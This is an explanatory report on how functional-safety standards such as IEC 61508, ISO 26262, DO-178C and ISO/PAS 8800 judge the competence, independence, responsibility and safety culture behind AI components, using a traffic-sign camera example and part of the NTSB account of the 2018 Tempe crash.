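# Assessing the developers and development processes behind AI components in safety standards

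## Why safety standards ask who built a component and how

A safety standard is a published document that sets out what a product's makers must do, and be able to show, before others rely on the product where its failure could injure people. Committees of engineers write most of these documents for bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An assessor applying a standard tests the product and studies how it behaves. The assessor also examines the people who made it and how they worked, because of the way complicated products fail.

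Most of these standards deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown or a car's automatic brakes. Some of these systems now contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a trained model.

### Worn parts and built-in mistakes

In a car camera component that recognises traffic signs, a solder joint may crack after years of vibration. This is a random failure, which the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs defines as one that occurs at a random time because a hardware mechanism has degraded the component. Nobody can predict which camera will fail next, but with enough cameras on the road, an engineer can calculate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the total hours of operation.

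Engineers can also add such rates together. According to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, each device in the chain that carries out a safety function has an average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, and the total for the chain must stay below the limit in the standard. If a sensor contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸, a controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and a brake actuator 5 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

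A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, data or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) defines it as a failure that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. Replacing the unit does not fix the problem, because the new one has the same mistake.

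*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case that Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve. The code left the valve open, as its programmers intended, and the reactor overheated even though no part had broken.

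Mistakes of this kind also affect every copy at once. Shaw's more recent example is the security firm CrowdStrike, which sent out a flawed configuration file in July 2024 and brought down 8.5 million Windows systems. A failure rate per hour means very little here, because the chance of failure from this cause went from nil one day to very high the next for any machine that loaded the file. A backup machine with the same file would have gone down too.

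In ISO/IEC's account, functional safety dealt mostly with random hardware failures when engineers built safety functions from hardware alone. Software shifted attention to systematic failures, which nobody could count in advance. The committees therefore wrote rules for the work in which people make the mistakes that cause them, covering how to specify, review, test, record changes and check one another's work.

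IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the general standard IEC 61508, explains the reasoning behind these rules unusually plainly. It acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets a developer claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if the developer has met all the requirements in the standard. Those requirements are based on "experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry". The figure for a safety function is therefore partly a measured rate and partly a convention that accepts compliance in place of a measurement of systematic failures.

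### Integrity levels

How much of this work a component needs depends on its integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorous development must be. Industrial engineers use the safety integrity level (SIL), car makers the automotive version (ASIL, from A up to D) and aircraft makers the design assurance level (DAL). In IEC 61508 each SIL also has a band of permitted failure frequencies. These are the bands for functions that work continuously or on frequent demand:

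| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The invented brake chain, at 8 × 10⁻⁸, falls in the SIL 3 band. IEC sets the floor at 10⁻⁹ because it regards that as the best a single, relatively complex system can achieve at present. Tests before release seldom run for close to the number of hours in the right-hand column, which is another reason for the rules on development.

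A low enough failure rate doesn't by itself qualify an element for a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC has a separate scale, systematic capability, for how well an element's development guarded against systematic faults. A controller with highly reliable electronics and carelessly specified software could have a failure rate fit for SIL 3 and still be unfit for a SIL 3 function.

Aviation does not use a failure rate for software. Its main software standard, DO-178C, assigns software a level based on the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must satisfy. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the counts for Levels A to D. Level E has no objectives.

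| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None on safety | 0 |

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells applicants who use DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their level and produce records showing that they did. The number of objectives changes unevenly between levels. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, both about the thoroughness of testing. One is a stricter measure of how fully the tests exercise the program's logic, and the other is a check on any compiled code that doesn't trace back to the source code. The higher levels also require independent checks on more of the work, which the number of objectives doesn't reflect. Level D drops 36 of Level C's objectives, including the one for low-level requirements, the detailed statements from which programmers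 write code. The omission of low-level requirements matters a good deal for neural networks.

### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose the maker of the traffic-sign camera gives an assessor three documents. A test sheet shows that the camera misread 12 of 10,000 speed-limit signs in night-time images that the developers had kept out of training. This is product evidence, which comes from testing, analysing or operating the component. A labelling log shows that two people labelled each training image separately and a third settled their disagreements. This is process evidence, which concerns how the component was developed. An organisation chart shows that the engineer who approved the release did not report to the manager responsible for the launch date. This is developer evidence, which concerns the competence, independence, culture and past conduct of the people and the organisation.

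Requirements about a product and requirements about how it was developed support different parts of a safety argument. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out to write down the reasoning implicit in DO-178C, since its text gives little explanation of why meeting its objectives should make software safe. They found a mix of objectives about the finished software, intermediate products and processes, and with few exceptions they could sort these into two arguments. The main argument concludes that the software performs its intended function safely. The confidence argument, which contains most of the process objectives, concerns whether there are good grounds to believe the main one.

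The second argument is needed because the camera's 12 errors in 10,000 are impressive only if the test images stayed out of training. If some leaked in, the same score is much weaker evidence of how the camera will perform on new signs. An assessor can't tell from the score alone whether that happened, but can tell from the records if they are true.

ISO's car standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262), similarly combines technical requirements with requirements for the development process. ISO explains that the process requirements serve to demonstrate an organisation's capability in functional safety.

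Neither the aviation standard nor the industrial one offers much proof that its rules suffice. In many places in the aviation standard, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason why a set of objectives justified the conclusion drawn from it, so they wrote only an assertion that meeting the objectives is enough. The justification given in the IEC standard is industrial experience. That experience comes from software people write by hand, so it may be a good reason to trust the rules for such software, but it is a weaker one for a component that gets its behaviour from data.

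### What training from data changes

Conventional development moves from requirements to design to code, with tests for each stage and recorded links (traceability) between them. Holloway and Graydon reduce the Level D case to two premises: the high-level requirements must faithfully refine what the system needs, and the finished code must satisfy those requirements. If the first premise fails, software can meet every written requirement and still fail to do what the system needs.

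A learned component conflicts with the first premise because nobody can refine "recognise stop signs" into statements about pixels that cover wet leaves, low sun and stickers. A team that could do so would have little need to train a model. The training images take the place of the missing detail. ISO/IEC call such functions "less specification-driven" and more driven by observation of the data, and warn that a model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases. A lack of photographs of snow-covered signs can therefore have the same effect as a missing requirement, and an assessor may find the gap only in the records of data collection.

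Shaw argues that real specifications for ordinary software are incomplete and keep changing, and that much of what a client wants never gets written down. The reactor example supports her. Ordinary software therefore differs from AI components in degree, though the difference is large. The reactor's programmers had a written sentence they could misread, and an assessor could have found it and asked what it meant.

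The next difficulty is the design. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) assesses a neural network that reads runway signs against each DO-178C objective for Level C. It treats the trained network as the software design, including the low-level requirements, and so marks the objective to develop those requirements as satisfied. Its evidence that the low-level requirements conform to standards is a peer review of the network. This meets the wording of the objective but seems unlikely to give the assurance the objective was meant to provide. Reviewers can check the number and type of the network's layers, but they can't spot a wrong weight as they could a wrong threshold in an ordinary low-level requirement, because no single weight has a meaning to check against a runway sign.

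The earlier *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that developers can satisfy the Level D objectives despite "major incompatibilities" between machine learning and traditional development. At least part of this success is probably because Level D doesn't require developers to specify low-level requirements, which are especially hard to provide for a neural network.

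Test coverage is also less informative for neural networks. With conventional code, engineers measure which parts of a program their tests have run, and a branch that no test has run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that has no purpose. In a typical image network, one picture passes through every layer, so a single test can run practically all the code. Engineers can instead check whether at least one test image has activated each neuron. But a neuron doesn't correspond to a requirement, and an error can result from a combination of activations that no test has produced. A network with 1,000 neurons, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, while a few dozen varied pictures might switch on every neuron at least once. ISO/IEC include the limits of test coverage in their list of problems for verification and validation, and the first problem on that list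 is the lack of any specification in advance.

Shaw is harsher about large language models, writing that their statistical basis cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. She cites Koopman's view that machine learning breaks the conventional development sequence because it is probabilistic. Taken literally, that argument would also rule out hardware, which IEC 61508 assesses largely with probabilities. The difficulty seems to be that a network's errors have systematic causes (the same image will normally produce the same wrong answer), but engineers can mostly describe them only with statistics, which change with the choice of images. The older approach used failure rates for random failures and rules for systematic ones. Learned components need some of both, but neither can be applied to them without difficulty.

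### The standards in late 2026

Committees in particular industries derive their own standards from IEC 61508. Its published edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The changes include more detailed requirements on people's competence and new requirements on the independence of those who check the work, so evidence about developers will count for more than it does under the 2010 edition.

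The new edition also defines where AI fits, using three technology classes from TR 5469. Existing rules are sufficient for Class I. They are insufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify further methods to close the gap. For Class III, engineers can't yet identify such methods. The 2025 IEC draft applies to Class I as it stands, but to Class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it provides integrity levels for the hardware that runs the algorithm but no provisions for the algorithm itself. According to IEC (2026), the software part of the standard has a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems.

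TR 22440 is the planned follow-up to TR 5469, which describes risks and methods but imposes no requirements. TR 5469 noted in 2024 that mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI and that some forbade it. A joint group from the AI and functional-safety committees is writing the new series, according to the British standards body BSI. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside the existing functional-safety standards, according to the German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a collection of examples, was at the committee-draft stage when its comment period ended on 11 April 2026. IEC 61508 is about to refer makers of Class II components to this series, which was still in draft during 2026.

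For cars, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of its next Part 8, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026. The standard deals with malfunctions, not with how well a system performs when nothing has malfunctioned. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as built but aren't good enough, such as a camera that can't make out a sign in fog. Many of the errors of a learned component fall into this category.

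ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to AI. ISO states in the introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would bring the remaining risk of an AI system down to an acceptable level, because the range of applications is so wide and the technology is changing so quickly. ISO therefore has neither a list of development steps that would suffice nor a pass mark for tests.

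Instead of the list, ISO gives principles for an assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to its evidence, and each project has to build its own. A developer who meets every requirement of IEC 61508 may claim the target, but the maker of the traffic-sign camera has to define "safe enough" for this camera on these roads, gather the relevant test results, data records and facts about the team, and persuade an assessor that together they support the claim. Two careful companies could make quite different arguments for much the same camera, and the assessor has no master list to check them against, so much depends on the competence of both the developers and the assessor.

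## Checking competence, responsibility and independence

The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, gave assessors little help in judging the people on a project because it covered competence in an informative annex, which companies did not have to follow. The second edition made competence compulsory for everyone who carries out an activity the standard covers, according to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*. Before that, the requirement applied only to the functional safety assessment.

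Generowicz (2013) points out in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety* that IEC left open how a company should define or assess competence. In Britain, much of the answer comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace-safety regulator, which wrote *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) with two professional bodies. Companies don't have to follow it, but HSE's inspectors may point to it as an example of good practice.

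### From a list of tasks to a named person

Under HSE's approach, a company first lists every activity on which safety depends, considers what could happen if someone did it badly, and groups related activities into roles. For the traffic-sign camera, one role might be planning which images to collect, another settling disputed labels and another approving the release. HSE also includes managers whose main contribution to safety is a decision about money, such as a director who affects the training data by cancelling a winter photography trip.

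Each role then needs criteria covering skills, knowledge and behaviour, and HSE wants them specific enough for a clear-cut judgement. "Understands data quality" would be a poor criterion, because almost anyone could claim to meet it. A better one would be "Has found a condition missing from a dataset, and can show what they did about it", because an assessor can check it.

Clause 6 of IEC 61508-1 lists factors for deciding how demanding the competence criteria should be. They include the person's responsibilities and level of supervision, the consequences if the system fails, the safety integrity level and the novelty of the design. A junior engineer adapting a proven parking sensor under close supervision needs much less competence than the person choosing a new training method for emergency braking. Not everyone needs to be a functional-safety expert, and The 61508 Association's *Competence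 Guidelines* give the example of someone installing a pressure transmitter. Similarly, a labeller can do good work without having read IEC 61508, but does need to know what to do with a speed-limit sign half hidden by a branch.

ABB, which supplies industrial control systems, asks candidates for functional-safety work to list their qualifications, training and past safety projects. For each project, they give the integrity level, their own responsibilities, and how complex and new the technology was. This is more useful than the number of years worked, since ten years of repeating one familiar design may be poor preparation for a new one. HSE adds evidence of how the person has performed, including past shortfalls and whether they improved.

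HSE illustrates the assessment with an imaginary software designer, John Smith, who is being assessed for a role working on SIL 2 and 3 shutdown systems for chemical plants. Smith presents a design for a controller that runs a sequence of operations in a car plant. He can explain its design constraints, such as checking the safety conditions in every state, and show how to test it. The assessor records that he is an experienced designer with no specific expertise in shutdown systems.

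For a minor gap in competence, HSE allows the person to do much the same job with precautions such as closer supervision. The supervisor may have to check the results, correct them and take overall responsibility. A larger gap requires training the person first or giving the work to someone else. The record should state who made the assessment, any restrictions, what kind of work it covers and when it expires. HSE also tells employers to empower staff to refuse work they haven't been assessed as competent to do, though refusing is probably hard a week before a launch.

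### What an AI component adds

Smith's case depends on how far competence transfers between jobs, and HSE is cautious about this even for ordinary software. HSE gives the example of a programmer who is competent to write engine-management software but doesn't know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail. It would not call that programmer fully competent to write suspension software, even though both systems are in cars. By the same reasoning, someone who has trained excellent image models for a shopping site has a good deal to learn before working on the traffic-sign camera.

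A project needs some of the extra skills to train and test its model. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that training data should represent the task the model will perform. Somebody on the project therefore has to know the roads well enough to notice what is missing from the images. Somebody also has to write labelling rules that two people will apply in the same way, and somebody has to keep the test images out of the training data.

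The team also needs to understand statistics, which an assessor can test with a question about the camera's results. The camera misread 12 of 10,000 night-time signs, or 0.12%. Suppose that 300 of those images showed snow and the camera read them all correctly. The assessor can ask what this shows about the camera's performance in snow. If the true error rate in snow were 1%, the chance of reading all 300 correctly would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore still compatible with an error rate of nearly 1%, about eight times the overall rate. The evidence is weaker still if all 300 images came from one afternoon's drive past the same dozen signs. A data lead who answers "the camera works in snow" has a gap in statistical understanding that a functional safety certificate would be unlikely to reveal.

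In nuclear regulation, the list of roles also includes the people who will use the component. Adelard treats human and organisational competence as a measure for dealing with AI failures, alongside human supervision. Operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise the symptoms of model failure and step in. This is a different skill from supervising a pump, because a model can give a wrong answer while every instrument shows that it is running normally.

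Britain's nuclear sector has detailed competence requirements, in Licence Condition 12, but the guidance on competence and the guidance on AI are not well connected. HSE's 2007 document sets out a method and leaves each company to find or write its own criteria. SCSC (2022), guidance on autonomous systems from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, concentrates on machine learning and excludes staff competence as a matter for the organisation. A company that follows both still has to decide what a competent data lead needs to know, and the assessor has to judge both that decision and the data lead.

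### Who may check whose work

Competent people still miss their own mistakes, so the car standard requires others to check their work. ISO calls these checks "confirmation measures" in Part 2 of ISO 26262. 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a Chinese engineering guide, distinguishes them by what the checker examines. In a confirmation review, the checker examines whether one important document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety plan, is correct, complete and consistent with the standard. In a functional safety audit, the checker examines whether the team followed the required process. In a functional safety assessment, the checker draws on both and also judges whether the safety measures are suitable and effective.

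ISO grades the checker's independence from I0 to I3. The right-hand column applies 42HOW's definitions to a review of the camera's safety plan.

| Grade | Who carries out the check | For the camera |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The check is advisable; if the company does it, someone other than the author must carry it out | A colleague, if the company chooses to have a review |
| I1 | A different person must do it | The engineer at the next desk |
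| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior | An engineer from the radar team |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product | A separate safety department or an outside firm |

The grade required depends on the type of check and becomes stricter as the ASIL rises. The training firm Omnex expects the next edition of ISO 26262 in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026), so the scheme should keep its present form until then.

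The grades have the advantage of being easy to verify. I2 requires a separate reporting line, so an organisation chart can show whether the engineer who approved the camera's release reported to the manager responsible for the launch date. For I3, the assessor must also find out who controls that engineer's budget and who can authorise release, because a department can be separate on the chart and still depend for its staff on the manager whose product it reviews. Even at I3, the checker may work for the same company as the developer, and when an outside firm does the checking, the developer usually pays it.

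Independent reviewers can also know less about the data. A close colleague may remember that half the snow images came from one drive, whereas an outsider will learn this only if someone recorded it. People with separate reporting lines may also think alike. Two engineers from different companies who learned machine learning from the same courses may overlook the same flaw in a test set. I3 therefore guards against pressure on the reviewer better than it guards against shared assumptions. A sensible company would have the close colleague review the data first and the independent department review it afterwards, even where the standard requires only the independent review.

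Independence also depends partly on the assessor's character. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Competency framework for independent safety assessors* includes maintaining independence among the behaviours an assessor needs, in addition to technical and auditing skills. HSE also wants companies to assess their assessors and guard against conflicts of interest.

### Who answers for what

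A competent team with independent reviewers can still leave a task undone because each person thought it belonged to someone else. This is more likely when companies share the work, as when a carmaker buys its camera from a supplier. According to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*, Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers the interfaces in such distributed developments. The two companies write a development interface agreement, which sets out who does each safety activity, what evidence each side reviews and which work products they exchange.

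Suppose the agreement for the camera makes the supplier responsible for the training data, and the carmaker later decides to sell the car in Norway too. The dataset has too few images of snow-covered signs, but the supplier doesn't know about the new market and the carmaker has never seen the dataset. Both have done what they agreed. A better agreement would name the person at the carmaker who must report a new market, the person at the supplier who must then check whether the data covers it, and the person who decides whether the camera is fit for sale there.

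The supplier may buy its labels from another firm. HSE lets a customer bring the supplier's staff into its own competence scheme, satisfy itself that the supplier has an effective scheme, or combine the two. In each case, the customer stays responsible for having enough confidence in the result. Assessing hundreds of labellers in another country one by one is hardly practical, so the camera maker would have to examine how the labelling firm trains and checks its staff. The camera maker could also relabel a sample of the images itself.

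Project managers often record responsibility in a RACI chart, a grid of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, find this too coarse for the supply chain of a learned component. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility: having the duties that come with a role, causing an outcome, being legally liable for it, and being morally answerable for it, which means that others can fairly ask for a justification. If a labeller mislabels a sign, the labeller helps to cause an error, but the person who should answer for it may be the manager who set a pace of 2,000 images a day. An AI system can also cause an outcome, but in their scheme it can't be morally answerable, so a person needs to answer for the work of an AI agent that labels images or writes code.

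Ryan and colleagues draw these relationships as a diagram that links each actor to decisions, actions and omissions, so that a reader can look for tasks with no owner or with two. They tried it on the death of a pedestrian hit by an automated car in Tempe, Arizona, and on a planned tool for advising clinicians, and report finding risks from gaps in responsibility. The clinical example is more relevant to an assessor because the tool was still being planned, and a missing owner is much harder to spot in advance than after an accident, when everyone knows which task went wrong.

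Names matter particularly in an assurance argument. A claim such as "the training images cover the weather in which the car will drive" depends on somebody's judgement of how much coverage is enough. If the argument identifies that person, the assessor can ask what they considered and left out. Without a name, the claim belongs to the whole company, and so many people may have contributed that nobody can say who was responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Names matter even more for machine learning, because Ryan and colleagues find little consensus on good practice that a developer could point to instead.

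One objection is that people who expect blame will hide their mistakes. Ryan and colleagues reply that being answerable is different from being guilty, and that someone who took reasonable care may have a good answer. This is right in principle, but they also expect lawyers to use the assurance argument after an accident to establish who neglected a duty. An engineer asked to sign a claim about training data could reasonably worry about that, even if the company says it won't blame people.

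### What a competence file is worth

Qualifications are the easiest part of the file to check. According to Generowicz in 2013, a candidate for functional safety engineer under the TÜV Rheinland scheme needed an engineering degree or equivalent and three years' experience in functional safety, and typically took a three-day course with an exam on the fourth day. Such an exam can test whether someone understands the standards and can calculate a failure rate. Generowicz thinks it can't practicably test whether they write robust software, draw complete requirements out of a client or judge how a change will affect safety. Asked which qualification best measures competence, Generowicz answers "none of them". That opinion carries some weight because Generowicz holds the scheme's higher, expert grade.

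HSE similarly says that a certificate can reduce the effort of an assessment but can't replace it. It says the employer should ask whether the exam came straight after the course, because an exam taken that soon may show little more than short-term memory.

These are the judgements of experienced people, but neither they nor the accident record can establish whether certified engineers build safer systems than uncertified ones. Generowicz attributes at least 90% of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012 to multiple systematic failures, and thinks the underlying problems tend to be managerial or organisational. HSE's *Why is competence important?* says that poor management of competence contributed to the disasters at Esso's Longford gas plant and BP's Texas City refinery, and warns that training alone isn't enough. These accidents are a good reason to take competence seriously, but a list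 of disasters leaves out the companies that managed competence just as badly and had no accident, so it can't show how much risk a better competence file would have removed. The accidents also suggest that assessors should spend more time on managers, whom Generowicz says the training courses largely ignored.

Companies developing AI components also have trouble finding people who know both safety and machine learning. The size of the shortage is hard to establish, but it clearly arises because each field takes years of practice, and HSE's suspension example suggests that experience in one can't replace experience in the other. HSE lets a company set competence requirements for a team as a whole, so a safety engineer and a data scientist can meet them together. That works only if each knows enough to ask the other the right questions. The data scientist may not realise that misreading a 30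 sign as an 80 is far more dangerous than misreading an 80 sign as a 30, and the safety engineer may not think to ask whether near-identical frames from one video ended up in both the training set and the test set.

The shortage also affects the assessors who have to judge the data scientist, and Generowicz lists the ability to assess competence among the things an exam can't test. Where suitable people are scarce, HSE's advice to look for ways of depending less on competence may be the most practical. For example, software can reject any test image taken on the same drive as a training image, so that nobody has to remember to check.

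Competence records also go out of date. STFC's *SC40*, a safety code from a British public research body, has staff renew their functional-safety training at least every five years. An engineer who trained in early 2022, before ISO published either TR 5469 or ISO/PAS 8800, could still be within that limit in December 2026. The engineer's record would be complete even if they knew nothing about either document.

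People can also complete a file just for the sake of completing it. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), by the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, reports "tick box" mentalities among users of ISO 26262 even after nearly 20 years of experience with the standard. Elaborate schemes may encourage this. The 61508 Association says that many people found the IET's very detailed 2015 code of practice on competence daunting, and that the IET followed it in 2022 with a simpler framework to help companies get started.

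Where a major accident is possible, HSE's *Competence assurance* directs inspectors to check whether a site's competence scheme concentrates on the tasks that prevent such accidents, since a site can have full training records that deal mostly with personal safety. An assessor of the camera could similarly start from a dangerous error, such as reading 30 as 80, and find out who was supposed to prevent it. The assessor can then ask that person to explain a real decision from the project, such as why they accepted a batch of disputed labels. Someone who did the work can usually explain it, including the parts that went badly. The engineer may also say they knew the labels were poor but had no time to redo them. In that case, more training would not have improved the labels. HSE lists time and commercial pressure among the reasons people fail to perform competently.

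## Assessing an organisation's safety culture

An engineer with no time to redo poor labels needs a manager who will delay the launch, and some reason to expect that asking won't harm their career. Whether employees can count on both is part of a company's safety culture. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) defines safety culture as the individual and shared values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that show in how an organisation manages safety, though it notes that no single definition exists. *Safety Culture*, a chapter in a book on automotive system safety, interprets the term in ISO 26262 as lasting values and attitudes that put safety ahead of competing goals when people make decisions.

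### Why prescribed steps aren't enough

ISO 26262 asks for a safety culture in addition to reviews, audits and documents, which people can complete with very different degrees of care. For example, two teams can each spend an afternoon on the hazard analysis for the traffic-sign camera. If one searches for ways the camera could mislead a driver and the other only changes the product name in last year's analysis, both still finish with the required work product. ATZelektronik's *Functional Safety*, an article from a car supplier, similarly distinguishes safety management, which people can write down and learn, from a safety culture, which requires them to change how they think.

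Rules also cannot cover every situation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes culture as a frame that permits certain actions, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one when safety requires it. It warns against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system, because permission to speak up changes little unless the people who hear a concern have the authority and incentive to act on it.

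A safety culture is the first objective ISO 26262 lists for a company's overall safety management. Companies must create and sustain one, but the positive and negative signs of a safety culture appear only in an informative annex. The neighbouring requirements are more concrete, and Omnex's *ISO 26262 2018 Overview for Engineers* (2019), a set of training slides, goes through them clause by clause. The two right-hand columns below give invented examples of what an assessor of the camera might find under each requirement.

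| Requirement | Encouraging | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Working communication between safety and other disciplines | Labellers' doubts about snow images reach the safety engineer within days | The safety engineer hears about them from a customer |
| Enough resources | Management pays for a winter photography trip | Management cancels the trip and leaves the claim about snow unchanged |
| Learning from other products | The team checks whether a fault in the parking camera could occur here | The same fault appears in both |
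| Enough authority for those responsible for safety | The safety manager has postponed a release | The safety manager may only advise |

Omnex also offers ten general examples of good practice, including visible commitment from managers, recognition for staff who improve safety, and reporting without fear of personal blame. Several of these come from workplace safety, which aims to prevent injuries to employees. They suit a camera developer less well, because hardly anyone gets hurt in a software office even if the company is careless about its products.

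### How assessors look for it

A staff survey is the cheapest way to assess safety culture. In *A method for quantitative measurement of safety culture based on ISO 26262*, Khabbaz Saberi, Benders and colleagues (2018) split safety culture into factors such as management commitment, awareness, flow of information, and knowledge and skills. They wrote questions for each factor, had outside experts review them, and tried the questionnaire in the vehicle-safety department of TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The results gave an indication of the department's culture and some points to improve. The trial covered only one department and had nothing to compare it with, so it can't show whether a high score separates good cultures from bad ones.

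Averages can also hide a problem in one team. Suppose 50 people work on the camera and 45 of them (90%) agree that they could delay a release over a safety concern. The overall result would look healthy even if the five who disagree were the entire test team, the people most likely to find a reason for delay. An assessor therefore needs results by team, though anonymity is hard to protect in a team of five.

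Interviews let the assessor ask for an example. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has a tool that inspectors use to judge the maturity of an organisation's culture against graded descriptions, recording their remarks beside each question. The descriptions guide the inspector's judgement, and an organisation isn't expected to match them in every detail. Two inspectors could presumably give the same organisation different grades, but someone else could see why from their remarks.

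The number of incident reports is hard to interpret, because a team that files 30 near-miss reports in a year may be more careless than a team that files two, or more honest. An assessor can learn more from what happened to each report. Omnex explains that ISO 26262 lets a team close a safety anomaly only if it has put an effective remedy in place or given reasons why the risk is acceptable. Someone must review those reasons, and unresolved anomalies go to the people responsible for functional safety. An assessor can pick a labeller's report about half-hidden signs, for example, and trace it to the person who closed it. If most reports are closed with "no action" and no reason, the team will probably stop writing them.

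Fear of blame also keeps problems out of the records. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a just culture, which is meant to balance open reporting with accountability. The balance is difficult in practice because careless staff have little reason to change if the company never holds anybody responsible.

Combining instruments helps because each has different weaknesses. *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture* (Perry, 2016) reports that the risk-management company DNV GL assessed its own culture using a company-wide survey, accident and incident data, one-to-one interviews and a review of its management system. If the survey shows that people feel free to report problems but the incident database is nearly empty, the assessor has reason to investigate the mismatch.

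Culture scores are subjective, and the answers behind them are easy to rehearse. Anyone asked whether safety comes first knows the right answer, and a company can coach 50 people in an afternoon. The best check is to compare what people say with decisions they have already taken, especially under schedule pressure. Suppose the camera's safety engineer objected to the release on 3 March and the company released it on 10 March. The assessor can ask what changed during that week. New test results or a decision not to sell the camera in snowy countries would be a good answer. If the evidence stayed the same and only the wording of the safety claim became more confident, the survey results deserve less trust.

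An organisation can coach staff for an interview much more easily than it can misrepresent a past decision, such as delaying a launch, unless it falsifies records. The assessor must still use judgement to choose which decisions to examine and to decide whether a delay was long enough. The reply therefore answers the objection about rehearsal better than the one about subjectivity.

Assessors should examine an organisation's safety culture directly rather than rely on its industry's reputation. Aviation is known for its safety culture, yet *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* describes Boeing's culture as a breeding ground for irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs.

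### Whether a good culture means fewer accidents

Researchers have not settled how well measures of safety culture predict safety performance. This is hard to test partly because serious accidents are rare. Suppose companies with a good culture have one serious accident every ten years on average, and companies with a poor culture have two. Over two years, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 0.4. If accidents occur independently, about 82% (e⁻⁰·²) of the companies with a good culture would have none, but so would about 67% (e⁻⁰·⁴) of those with a poor culture, even though their risk is double.

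A study of several hundred companies could detect that difference, but researchers would still have to separate cause from effect. An accident may make staff more critical of their employer, so low scores can result from accidents as well as predict them. Researchers can reduce this problem by running the survey first and counting the accidents that follow. The scores and the accident figures should also come from different people, because staff who dislike their managers may give low scores and also remember more near misses.

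An assessor judging one company can use a culture score to choose which teams or decisions to examine more closely. The assessor can't convert the score into a failure rate or confirm it with a clean accident record.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This is the accident on which Ryan and colleagues tried out their diagrams of responsibility. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB reconstructed what the software did from its own logs:

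| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary after each change, otherwise travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
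| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow gently and sounded an alert |

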